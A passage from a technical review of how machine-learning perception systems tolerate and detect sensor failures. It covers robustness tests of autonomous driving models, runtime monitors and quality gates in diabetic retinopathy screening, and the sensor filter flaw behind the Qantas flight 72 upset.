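Gaps in the data can also cause problems after they end. *ADPerf* (2025) describes a driving system whose tracker deletes an obstacle after more than a second without a detection. When dropped frames caused the deletion, the tracker treated the obstacle as a new object with no history once it was detected again. The system then predicted the obstacle's path badly and replanned so often that the car stopped making progress.

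Huang and colleagues confirmed that side cameras matter in tests on a real electric van. A model called LTF, which uses three camera views, completed a 143-metre route with a right turn on all five trips. When the researchers blacked out the two side views, the van left its lane on both trips and the safety driver had to take over.

Some recent driving models build on vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that these driving models tolerate most sensor damage better than other driving models do, but still not well enough.

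### Cameras combined with lidar

A second type of sensor can reduce the effect of a failure. *DepthFusion* (2025) tested a detector that combines camera and lidar on recorded drives with simulated bad weather, lost data and misaligned sensors. The detector's mean average precision fell from 69.8% on clean data to 63.1% across all these conditions. In simulated bad weather, it fell by less than three points.

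Some of this tolerance exists because the camera contributes little. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports a score of 68.3% with the front picture missing and 67.8% with half the pixels of each object masked. It notes that camera failures matter less than lidar failures because such detectors rely mainly on lidar. These scores are not a sound basis for ranking the two detectors. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out that studies in this field differ in how they damage the data, how severely they damage it, and how they score the result.

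Misalignment can be more dangerous than detection scores indicate. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, fed damaged camera and lidar data to a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a public street with parked cars. When they shifted the lidar data out of alignment, the software kept at least 79% of its normal detections, but the car failed at all three severity levels, twice by collision. The lidar software groups points by geometric rules rather than with a learned model, so the result is mainly a warning about how detection errors affect the rest of a car. The team did not misalign a camera.

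### Making a model more tolerant

The simplest method is to train on damaged data. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained a network that steers from camera images, adding one artificially damaged copy of each training image. They then tested the original and retrained networks with real mud on the windscreen, raindrops, low sun and a wet road, driving each network three times in each condition. The original network completed one of its 12 runs, and the retrained one completed all 12.

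Retraining did not measurably worsen performance in normal conditions. The retrained network kept slightly closer to the intended path, with an average deviation of 1.02 against 1.18. But the team trained and tested both networks on the same street and made only three runs per condition.

Retraining a model for other reasons can make it less tolerant of sensor failures. Huang and colleagues adapted a model trained in simulation to real streets by training it on 1,000 ordinary local pictures. It then reacted 2.4 times as strongly as before to darkened images and 3.4 times as strongly to compressed ones. Another model showed no such effect. A team therefore has to repeat its robustness tests after every update.

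For models with several sensors, developers can also hide a whole sensor during part of the training, so that the model learns to work without it. If they hide the camera with probability p and the lidar with probability q, the model learns to minimise an average error:

L = (1 − p − q) L_both + p L_lidar + q L_camera

Here L_both is the error with both sensors, L_lidar the error with lidar alone, and L_camera the error with the camera alone. With p and q both at 0.25, only half the training covers the normal case, in which both sensors work, so accuracy on clean data may suffer.

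This method prepares the model for a missing sensor, which is easier to handle than one that delivers wrong data. *SARFusion* (2026) criticises many existing methods for focusing on the loss of whole sensors and on types of damage chosen in advance. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module to an existing camera-lidar detector and reports improvements both when a sensor's data is missing and when it is corrupted.

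A third approach changes how much each sensor counts. *SARFusion* estimates how reliable the sensors are across the whole scene, combines this with evidence about each object, and then uses the camera, the lidar or both for that object. A far-off car in fog and a nearby pedestrian in the same scene might need different choices.

Developers can also let the model keep adjusting itself on the road. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested this with five models under the strongest level of simulated noise. All five drove better on average over ten simulated routes, but results got worse in some scenarios in a separate test on recorded data. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because it used each model's best configuration where there were several. The researchers have not yet worked out when the adjustment should start and stop.

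### What training cannot restore

All these methods depend on useful information surviving somewhere in the data. Huang and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Let X be the original sensor data and Y a damaged version of it that contains nothing new about the scene. Then the lowest risk that any model can reach satisfies:

R(Y) ≥ R(X)

A model given X could damage it to produce Y, so it can do anything a model given Y can do. The lowest achievable risk with X is therefore no higher than with Y, and the two are equal only if the best decision never needs the information missing from Y. Training can bring a model's risk closer to the lowest achievable with Y, but not below it.

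In practice, how well a model absorbs a sensor failure depends on whether it can infer the missing input from the rest. For example, it can often estimate distance from a single picture, but it cannot infer that a car is approaching from outside the picture.

Huang and colleagues tested this by cropping camera images and retraining the driving model ReCogDrive on them. When the crop kept 60% of the width and height, the retrained model's extra error in turns equalled about 20% of the improvement from training on full images, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero. When the crop kept 30%, the extra error was 77% of that improvement. In turns, the car's position two seconds later was outside even the 60% crop about 80% of the time.

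For the same number of pixels lost, cutting off the edges of the image changed the planned paths 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as lowering the resolution of the whole image. This supports giving the model responsibility for moderate noise and blur, which spread the loss over the image. Opaque dirt and a missing side camera completely remove part of the scene, so the system needs another sensor that covers the same area, or a fallback.

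### Simulated damage and real faults

Nearly all these experiments use simulated damage, so the robustness limits they find are only as reliable as the simulation. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests how well simulated damage stands in for real conditions, using networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It compares each network's score on simulated damage with its score on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night.

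| Simulated damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The squared correlation, which is the share of the differences between networks that the simulation accounts for, is about 75% for snow but only 12% for fog. Even a high correlation shows only which networks do better than others, not how far their scores will fall. This is a problem for a team that plans to set a fog limit in simulation, as in the stop-sign example by Paterson and colleagues.

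The choice of simulation also affects the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the same lidar software on three simulations of fog. At the most harmful setting of each, the software lost 13%, 27% and 48% of its detections.

Sometimes the simulation itself causes the failure. Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a camera that skips demosaicing, the step that combines single-colour pixels into a full-colour picture. Several detectors scored zero because the damaged images were larger than the originals and the software could not process them.

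None of these comparisons involved a broken camera. A frozen picture is probably the easiest fault to simulate, because replaying an old frame gives the model the same pixels as a real freeze. The problems that accompany a real freeze are harder to reproduce, such as wrong timestamps or the failure of a second sensor that shares the camera's processor.

Realism seems to matter less for training than for testing. In the experiment with real mud and rain, training on fairly crude simulated damage was enough to make the network more tolerant, but testing on that simulated damage would not have shown how much real mud the network could tolerate.

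### Averages that hide collisions

Average performance is a poor guide to collision risk. In *Bridging Past and Future*, using only the front camera increased the average error of the planned path by 15%, from 0.59 to 0.68 metres, but more than doubled the collision rate. When Huang and colleagues cropped the images fed to a model called TCP in simulation, it completed about as much of each route as before, but the share of routes with a collision rose from 6.7% to 40%.

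The same problem occurred with a van on a real road. While a person was driving, the paths LTF planned with the side views blacked out were typically within 0.77 metres of the driven path. An error that small might have passed an offline test, but the van left its lane both times the model was in control.

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the two kinds of test. For the camera-based network, the correlation between steering error on recorded data and failure rate on the road was 0.56. None of the five cases with the largest steering errors was among the five with the highest failure rates.

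The mismatch between lost detections and driving outcomes was even clearer with lidar. The team thinned out the lidar points in two ways. One removed up to 35% of detections, and the car still completed the route. The other removed at most 6%, but the car crashed at two of the three severity levels. The team noticed that parked cars briefly disappeared from the detections and then returned. Missing an object for a few frames hardly affects the average, but it can happen at a critical moment.

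Good detection does not prevent every collision. In 95.9% of the simulated crashes examined in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), a driving model with undamaged sensors had detected the other road user in at least half of the relevant frames. A requirement that covers only detection would not address most of those crashes.

These results support the proposal in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that researchers report performance at each level of severity, together with collisions, emergency braking and lane departures. A curve of performance against severity would show the level at which a model's performance drops sharply, which an engineer needs to know to divide responsibility.

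### How tolerance can hide a failing sensor

A serious objection to making models more tolerant is that they will hide a failing sensor if the system judges its sensors by the quality of the model's output. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods that combine sensors can mask the damage without identifying which sensor is faulty or why.

A small calculation with invented values shows how complete the masking can be. Suppose a car estimates the distance to a pedestrian with a typical error of 0.2 metres from lidar and 2 metres from the camera. If it weights each estimate by its reliability and the errors are independent, the combined error is:

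1 / √(1/0.2² + 1/2²) ≈ 0.199 metres

If the camera fails and the system gives it no weight, the error rises by one millimetre to 0.200 metres, a change nobody could detect by looking at the output. The car seems to work normally, but it has lost its backup, and the next lidar fault will leave it with no working sensor.

The experiment with blacked-out rectangles suggests that this can happen with learned models too. At severity 50, the six-camera models had no more collisions than usual, and at severity 80 they all failed. A system that monitored its cameras by measuring how well the car was driving would have had no warning at severity 50.

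The best approach is to measure the health of each sensor separately, before the model processes its data. For example, camera electronics can check for dead pixels. Possenti and colleagues also describe a method that uses radar as a reference to diagnose faults in the camera and lidar. This method depends on the radar being free of faults, so something else would have to check it.

If the system has such checks, the model does not need to be made less tolerant of sensor failures. The model keeps the car safe for the moment, while the separate check slows the car or calls for a repair. The allocation table should therefore list a monitor even for failures that the model handles well.

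A model can also appear tolerant because it makes little use of the camera. One that ignored the camera would pass every test with damaged pictures. Huang and colleagues check for this by replacing the picture with plain grey and measuring how much the planned path changes. After they retrained ReCogDrive, it reacted much less to disturbances but also less to the grey picture, so part of its apparent robustness came from relying less on the camera.

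### From test results to a requirement

A robustness requirement needs a numerical limit, and the van experiments show how to find one. Huang and colleagues delayed the delivery of LTF's plans to the controller, which kept using the van's current position. At speeds of up to 4 metres per second, the van completed all three trips at each of two extra delays, 0.5 and 1.0 seconds, but failed both trips with an extra delay of 2.0 seconds.

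An engineer could turn this into two matching requirements:

- **Model and controller:** On this route, at no more than 4 metres per second and with current position data, the van shall stay in its lane when plans arrive up to 1.0 second later than normal.
- **Rest of the system:** If the extra delay exceeds 1.0 second, a monitor that uses the camera's own capture times shall stop the van.

The limit is 1.0 second because the experiment tested no delay between 1.0 and 2.0 seconds. Both requirements use the same number, so no delay falls between them. The limit also depends on speed. With the extra second, the plans were typically 2.34 seconds old, so the van travelled about 9.4 metres on each plan. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in 0.7 seconds.

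Three successful trips are far too few to prove the first requirement. Even if the true success rate were only 37%, three trips in a row would succeed about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The engineer would need many more trips, including some in which a person or vehicle appears during the delay. To estimate e, the risk formula's term for the chance of a dangerous error, the engineer would also have to count dangerous errors for this failure separately.

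The evidence applies only to the version of the model the engineer tested. When Huang and colleagues retrained LTF on 2,667 local examples, its error on recorded drives fell, but the van drifted out of its lane on both trips, even without added delay.

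## Tests and clinical use of systems that detect bad input

A limit such as the van's one-second delay is useful only if the vehicle has a runtime monitor that detects when a delay exceeds it. The simplest monitors check one number against a limit, while the most complex compare a whole picture with the model's training data. All of them miss some failures, and most sometimes reject good input. Clinics that screen people for diabetic eye disease are familiar with this problem because their software can reject a poor photograph, and somebody then has to examine the patient another way.

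### What each check can detect

A range check tests whether a reading is physically possible. It catches a disconnected thermometer that reports 999 degrees or a completely black camera picture, but misses any wrong value that is still plausible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. A reading of 25 would pass a range check on either scale, although 25°C is a warm day and 25°F is below freezing.

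A rate check limits how much a reading may change from one moment to the next. If a car's measured speed jumps from 10 to 30 metres per second in a tenth of a second, the sensor must be wrong, because the acceleration would be about 20 times gravity. The check misses slow drift, which stays under the limit at every step, and stuck readings, which don't change at all. Engineers can add a check for readings that change too little, but a working speed sensor in a parked car would trigger it.

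Timing checks use the time at which the sensor took each measurement and the order in which the measurements arrive. They catch late, missing and out-of-order frames if the clocks agree. If the camera's clock runs 0.3 seconds ahead of the computer's, a frame that is 0.4 seconds old will appear 0.1 seconds old and pass a 0.2-second limit.

Comparing each frame with the one before it catches a simple freeze but misses a short loop of old frames, since neighbouring frames in the loop differ. Comparing each frame with the last few hundred would also catch the loop. None of these checks detects dirt or fog, because a dirty or foggy picture is new and arrives on time.

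EyeArt, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, needs usable pictures of both eyes. In a Norwegian study, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* (2025), researchers got round this requirement by uploading the same pictures for both eyes, and EyeArt gave them a result. The program evidently did not treat identical pictures of the left and right eyes as an error.

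Comparing two sensors can expose a failure even when each one looks normal by itself. If the lidar places a pedestrian at 20 metres and the camera places the same pedestrian at 35, at least one of them is wrong. Two sensors alone can't show which, but a third may. The sensors must measure the same thing in the same area, so lidar can't confirm the colour of a traffic light. A comparison will miss failures with a shared cause, such as fog that hides the same pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar.

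The less accurate sensor limits what a comparison can reveal. A common test divides the difference between two distances, d₁ and d₂, by the error that engineers expect from both sensors together:

z = |d₁ − d₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors of the two sensors. With the same invented errors as before, 0.2 metres for the lidar and 2 metres for the camera, the denominator is about 2 metres. If the alarm goes off when z exceeds 3, the camera can be wrong by about 6 metres without triggering it.

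A blockage detector relies on dirt staying in the same place on the lens while the scene changes as the car moves. The software might look for parts of the picture that don't change during 30 seconds of driving. This finds opaque mud, but a thin film that only lowers contrast can look like haze. The car's own bonnet never moves in the picture either, so engineers have to tell the software to ignore it.

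This kind of detector is also slow. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 400 metres in 30 seconds. A sudden splash of mud needs a faster check, such as one that looks for an abrupt loss of detail in part of the picture. That check would miss dirt that builds up over a week, so a car may need both kinds of detector.

### Late alarms and false alarms

Engineers judge a monitor by its detection rate, its false alarm rate and its delay. The detection rate is the share of failures it catches, and the delay is the time between the start of a failure and the alarm.

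A detection rate is of little use unless it states how soon the failures must be detected. In the earlier example of a frozen camera, the car had 1.6 seconds to begin braking. Suppose a monitor eventually detects 99% of all freezes, but detects only 90% of all freezes soon enough for the car to meet that deadline. In the 9% detected too late, the car can't stop before it reaches the pedestrian, though braking may make the impact less severe.

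The value of c in the risk formula, the share of episodes that the system catches in time, should therefore be:

c = P(T ≤ D)

T is the time from the start of the failure until the car responds, and D is the deadline. If the monitor never detects the failure, T is infinite. In the frozen-camera example, c is 0.90 instead of 0.99, so the risk from frozen images is ten times as high.

Engineers can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting more delay or more missed failures. If the errors of the camera and lidar follow a normal distribution, z will exceed 3 by chance in about 0.27% of comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, that produces about 97 false alarms an hour.

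The monitor could raise an alarm only after three suspicious comparisons in a row, which would delay the alarm by 0.2 seconds. If the errors were independent, false alarms would drop to about one in 1,400 hours. Errors in successive frames are seldom independent, so false alarms would be more frequent than this. The rule would also miss a fault that spoils two frames out of every three, because such a fault never produces three bad frames in a row.

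Even one false alarm in 1,400 hours is a lot if the real failure is rare. If the failure happens once in 10,000 hours, about seven out of eight alarms will be false. Drivers or operators who get used to false alarms may start to ignore the alarm, so engineers also have to consider how people will respond.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong answers

The checks so far look for particular failures. An out-of-distribution detector, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, instead measures how much an input differs from the training data, so it may catch a failure that nobody has listed. It could flag fog thicker than any in the training pictures, or a type of lens damage that the developers did not anticipate.

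A system that detects bad input will usually miss a frozen picture, and the mathematics of changing data explains why. Hodge and colleagues define a "covariate shift" as a change in p(x), the probability of each input x, while p(y|x), the probability of each correct answer y given that input, stays the same. The causes they list include cameras that produce blurred images and mountings that wear out and vibrate. These faults change the pictures, but a picture of a pedestrian still means that a pedestrian is there.

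When the camera image freezes, by contrast, p(x) hardly changes for single frames, but p(y|x) changes because the picture no longer matches the road in front of the car.

A more general problem with using these detectors as evidence of safety is that a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned it from the few examples in the training data. The model may also fail to learn another sign because of the training settings the developers chose.

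They define out-of-distribution broadly enough to also include the gap left by those settings. But a detector that only measures resemblance to the training data has no basis for flagging that sign. A detector can also make the opposite error and reject something the model handles well, as SMIRK's did with the construction worker.

The following invented figures for 10,000 pictures show how much this can matter:

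| | Model is right | Model is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pictures | 9,400 | 100 | 9,500 |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 400 | 100 | 500 |

A perfect out-of-distribution detector would flag all 500 unfamiliar pictures and none of the others, so it would get a perfect score on a test of recognising unfamiliar pictures. But it would catch only half of the model's 200 errors, and the model would have been right about 400 of the 500 flagged pictures. The error rate would fall from 2% on all the pictures to about 1.05% on those the detector let through.

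A team could use that perfect score to support the claim that the car can detect unfamiliar surroundings, but using it for c in the risk formula would be a mistake. To estimate c, the team has to run the model and the detector on the same inputs and count how many of the model's dangerous errors the detector catches in time.

### A gate for eye photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams, but many don't get them. Software that reads photographs of the retina could let a family doctor's staff do the screening.

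IDx-DR was the first system that the US regulator, the FDA, authorised to diagnose diabetic retinopathy without a doctor checking the images. One algorithm checks the quality of four photographs, two of each eye, and a second looks for disease. The second algorithm gives no result unless the photographs pass the quality check. In effect, poor photographs are outside the diagnostic model's permitted use, and the quality check enforces that limit.

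In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe a gate with separate detectors for the visible area of the retina, the focus, the colour balance and the exposure. Within seconds, the operator learns whether the photographs are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. As in a car, the warning has to come while someone can still act on it, and here the operator can retake a photograph only while the patient is still at the camera.

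The trial tested the system in ten primary care practices, where existing staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. Among the 819 patients with a full set of results, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest (its specificity). A nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the picture quality that newly trained staff could achieve.

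The gate rejected 33 of the 852 patients whose eyes experts had also graded, so 96.1% got a result. To reach that rate, more than a third of patients needed at least one retry, and 23.6% needed eye drops to widen their pupils. The staff and the drops were part of the system that produced photographs the model could use.

The trial's result depends partly on what happens to the 33 rejected patients, for whom the model gave no answer. Ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would reduce the observed sensitivity to 173 out of 208, or 83%, which is below the trial's goal of more than 85%. If the practice instead sends all 33 to a specialist, who finds the disease in those ten, the figure becomes 183 out of 208, or 88%, but 23 patients without the disease also see the specialist.

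### What rejection cost patients in Thailand

Google tested its eye-screening software in busier clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 sites in Thailand. They found that clinics with limited resources could not always take pictures of the quality the model required.

*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, reports that the share of images rejected in Thailand ranged from 8% to 39%, presumably because conditions varied so much between sites.

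A patient whose picture was rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected picture showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing the pictures. Editing is risky because a brighter or sharper picture may pass the quality check even though no edit can restore detail the camera didn't record.

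The clinic's internet connection to the gate was another weak point, because each picture had to be sent to software running on remote computers. One nurse described a morning when patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff could screen only ten in the first two hours. When the connection is slow, a result that should take minutes can arrive too late to retake the picture.

During the study, the researchers changed how rejected pictures were handled but kept the gate and the model in place. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that eye specialists began to review each rejected picture alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring the patient. She says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

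### Gates that let bad pictures through

With a lenient quality check, fewer people go home without a result, but some of the results will be worthless. In India, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) compared a program's quality check with the judgement of human graders. In Denmark, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, made a similar comparison for a program called RetinaLyze.

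| Study | Judged ungradable by people | Of these, rejected by the software | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 50 of 686 eyes | 4 | 8% |
| Denmark | 68 images (18.6%) | 0 | 0% |

The Indian program accepted every eye that the graders had accepted, but it stopped only 8% of the bad pictures. The study reports these results as a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 8% for "gradability". The specificity matters more for safety, and a reader who saw only the sensitivity might think the check was excellent.

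Of the 50 eyes that the graders rejected, 21 had a cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens. The program rejected none of those 21. A cataract affects the picture much as a thin film on a camera lens does, and the program's check apparently couldn't detect the cataracts.

The Danish results show how software may miss disease when it accepts a bad picture. RetinaLyze counts red spots on the retina that may be signs of disease, and shows a green result if it finds none. A blurred picture may show no spots, so the result can be green even if the eye is diseased. Krogh and colleagues included 62 of the images that the human checkers had called ungradable in their accuracy analysis, and their figures imply that 58 of these got a green result. Similarly, a pedestrian detector may find an empty road because the lens is dirty.

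Two of the 58 came from eyes with the disease. The program's overall sensitivity was 73.7% with the poor images included and 80.0% with them excluded. These figures come from only 19 and 15 diseased eyes, respectively, so the true difference could be much larger or zero.

The human judgement used as the standard is also uncertain. The two Danish checkers agreed on 89.2% of images, and the researchers classed an image as ungradable whenever the checkers disagreed. That suggests that only about 28 of the 68 images looked ungradable to both checkers, though the software missed all of those too.

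Reviewing a sample of accepted pictures can show that a quality gate like this is letting bad ones through. In an evaluation in England described by Retinal Physician, people reviewed a random 10% of the cases that the software had cleared. In the Danish study, a 10% sample would have included about six of the 58 bad pictures with green results. That is enough for a clinic to notice a problem, but not in time to help the patients whose bad pictures were outside the sample.

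### Accuracy and rejection belong together

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of IDx-DR without eye drops at a German diabetes centre. Staff couldn't take any pictures of 98 of the 1,716 patients and got an incomplete set for another 35. IDx-DR's input check then rejected the images of 438 patients, or 25.5% of the total. The remaining 1,145 patients, two-thirds of the total, got a result.

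An ophthalmologist examined all the patients with dilated pupils and found more than mild disease in 313. The sensitivity of IDx-DR depends heavily on how the calculation treats those without a result:

| Patients without a result | Cases found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 165 of 183 | 90.2% |
| Counted as missed | 165 of 313 | 52.7% |
| All examined by an ophthalmologist | 295 of 313 | 94.2% |

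Poschkamp and colleagues report the first two percentages, and the third follows from their figures. All three are correct. The first describes the model on pictures that it accepts, the second describes the software with no fallback, and the third describes a screening programme with a perfect fallback.

Under the third option, the clinic would refer 900 patients, 48% fewer than if it sent everyone for a specialist examination. Of these, 571 would have no result from the software, because the gate rejected their pictures or the pictures were missing. That is more than the 329 who would be referred because of the disease.

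The study's figures also imply that 45 of the 98 people whom staff couldn't photograph (46%) had more than mild disease, compared with 16% of those who got a result. Leaving them out would therefore miss many people who needed treatment or closer follow-up. Among patients whose pictures were incomplete or rejected, the share was about 18%, so the gate itself introduced much less bias.

An ophthalmologist who looked at the same photographs could grade those of 1,217 patients, only 72 more than IDx-DR, which suggests that most of the pictures IDx-DR rejected really were poor. Having specialists review rejected pictures, as in Thailand, would probably have settled few of these cases. Eye drops might have helped more, since nearly a quarter of patients in the US trial needed them to get a result.

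The camera alone doesn't explain the rejections. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) used the same Topcon model that took nearly all the German pictures, also without drops. Only 4 of its 1,996 images were ungradable, but the study used EyeArt, different patients and uniform lighting. A rejection rate therefore depends on the patients, staff, room, camera and image-quality check together, so a clinic can't assume its rate will match another's.

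The German study ran a second program, RetCAD, on the same photographs. RetCAD gives each photograph a quality score from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting those below 25, but it still gives them a disease score. It recommended rejection for 120 patients, about 7%. Its cut-off may be too low, because photographs that an ophthalmologist called uninterpretable scored 32 on average.

Which program is better depends on how the clinic handles patients without a result. Among patients with a result, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 90% and RetCAD 70%. If patients without a result count as missed, sensitivity is 53% for IDx-DR and 60% for RetCAD. If they all see an ophthalmologist, it is 94% for IDx-DR and 74% for RetCAD, but IDx-DR then requires 900 referrals and RetCAD 369.

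A clinic can also lower the score at which RetCAD refers patients. With a lower threshold, RetCAD's sensitivity rose to 94% on patients with pictures and 80% on all patients. Poschkamp and colleagues chose that threshold using the same patients they measured the improvement on, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for the share of all cases that a screening programme finds:

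S = a s + (1 − a) r

Here, a is the share of people with the disease whose pictures the software accepts, s is its sensitivity on those pictures, and r is the share of the remaining cases that the fallback finds. For IDx-DR in Germany, a is 183/313, or 0.585, and s is 0.902, so S = 0.527 + 0.415r.

A company that reports only s can improve it by rejecting more of the difficult pictures. This would reduce a, and could worsen S if the fallback is poor. A published sensitivity should therefore come with the share of patients rejected, the share of these who had the disease, and what happened to the rejected patients.

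Many studies don't report data on ungradable images. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, calls this a major limitation of the studies it covers and cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies had left such images out of their results. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, assessed accuracy on patients with gradable pictures. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (2026), from China, also left out poor pictures but reported the numbers. Of 1,847 patients, 99 didn't complete the imaging, and 3.0% of the remaining eyes had poor-quality pictures.

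### A fallback also has to work

Specialists who work from photographs also miss disease, so a second look at a poor photograph is a weaker fallback than an examination with dilated pupils. In a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, and the specialists' was 84.8%. In Germany, the ophthalmologist who worked from photographs found 78% of cases among the patients whose images were gradable.

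Even a perfectly accurate examination helps only the patients who attend it. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which 22% of those given an ordinary referral completed an eye examination, compared with 100% of those whom software screened on the spot. If patients without a result in Germany had attended at the same 22% rate, r would be 0.22 and the programme would have found about 62% of cases. The trial's participants were much younger than most of the German patients, so the real attendance rate could be quite different. A clinic can measure its own rate by counting how many of its patients without a result attend.

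## What accident and defect investigations found

A clinic can count how often its fallback works, but with aircraft and cars, outsiders usually learn who was meant to handle a failing sensor only after an accident, when investigators publish what each part of the system did.

Investigators found that false sensor readings on Qantas flight 72 passed a filter that engineers had built to stop them. In each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they found that software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor and left the pilots to correct the result. US regulators suspect that in a group of Tesla crashes, software meant to detect poor visibility warned drivers too late or not at all.

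The functions that went wrong on the two aircraft used rules written by engineers, not learned models, so the aviation cases don't show how a neural network reacts to strange data. But the failures involved sensors, filters, backups and people, which a neural network also depends on. A model receiving data through the Qantas filter would have been given the same false reading.

### The filter on Qantas flight 72

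On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. One of the three units that supply its flight computers with speed, altitude and other measurements began to send false values. Two minutes later, the aircraft suddenly pitched nose down and threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The pitch-down injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

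*In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the dive to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the A330's computers push the nose down when they calculate that a stall is near.

For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units, the middle value, which a single wild reading can't move. This did not suit the angle of attack, because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, sensors 2 and 3 could agree with each other and both be wrong. Airbus therefore used a different procedure, which in simplified form worked like this:

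1. Twenty-five times a second, the computer compared the three angles with their median.
2. Normally it used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast that average could change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 was too far from the median, the computer ignored both and reused its last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. If any sensor stayed too far from the median for more than 1 second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
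5. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computer took one fresh average without comparing the sensors or limiting the change. It then went back to step 2.

This procedure stopped nearly every kind of false reading. If a sensor jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computer rejected it after 1 second, before needing a fresh average. If a sensor produced one short spike, the spike ended before the 1.2 seconds were up. Further spikes during the 1.2 seconds had no effect.

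In effect, step 5 assumed that any reading still in use after 1.2 seconds must be good. Two short spikes could break that assumption if the second was present exactly when the computer took its fresh average. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with these values:

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Angle the computer used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | First false spike | Stored value of 2.3° |
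| Less than 1 second | Back to normal, too soon for rejection | Stored value of 2.3° |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike, 50.6° | (50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Back to normal | Falls gradually from 26° |

The limit on how fast the angle could change made things worse, because it did not apply to the jump up to 26° but slowed the return to the true value. Two protective functions responded to the false angle and together moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10°.

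The captain pulled back on his control stick immediately, but the computers overrode his input for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he brought it back to its altitude. Less than three minutes after the first dive, it pitched down again, less sharply. A different flight computer was in control by then, but it used the same procedure and received data from the same faulty unit. Having several computers protects an aircraft if one of them breaks, but not if they all use the same flawed procedure.

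### Why Airbus did not find the pattern

Airbus introduced the flaw while correcting an earlier one. It had first planned to use the filter from its smaller A320, which did not store a value for 1.2 seconds. On a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computer rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the filter to prevent this. It chose 1.2 seconds because it considered that the longest the aircraft could rely on a stored value while manoeuvring, so the computer then had to take a fresh reading.

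Airbus then repeated its safety assessment. Its engineers identified the right hazard, a dive that the crew could not counteract, but found only one way false angles could cause it, which was for two units to send them at the same time. They calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them.

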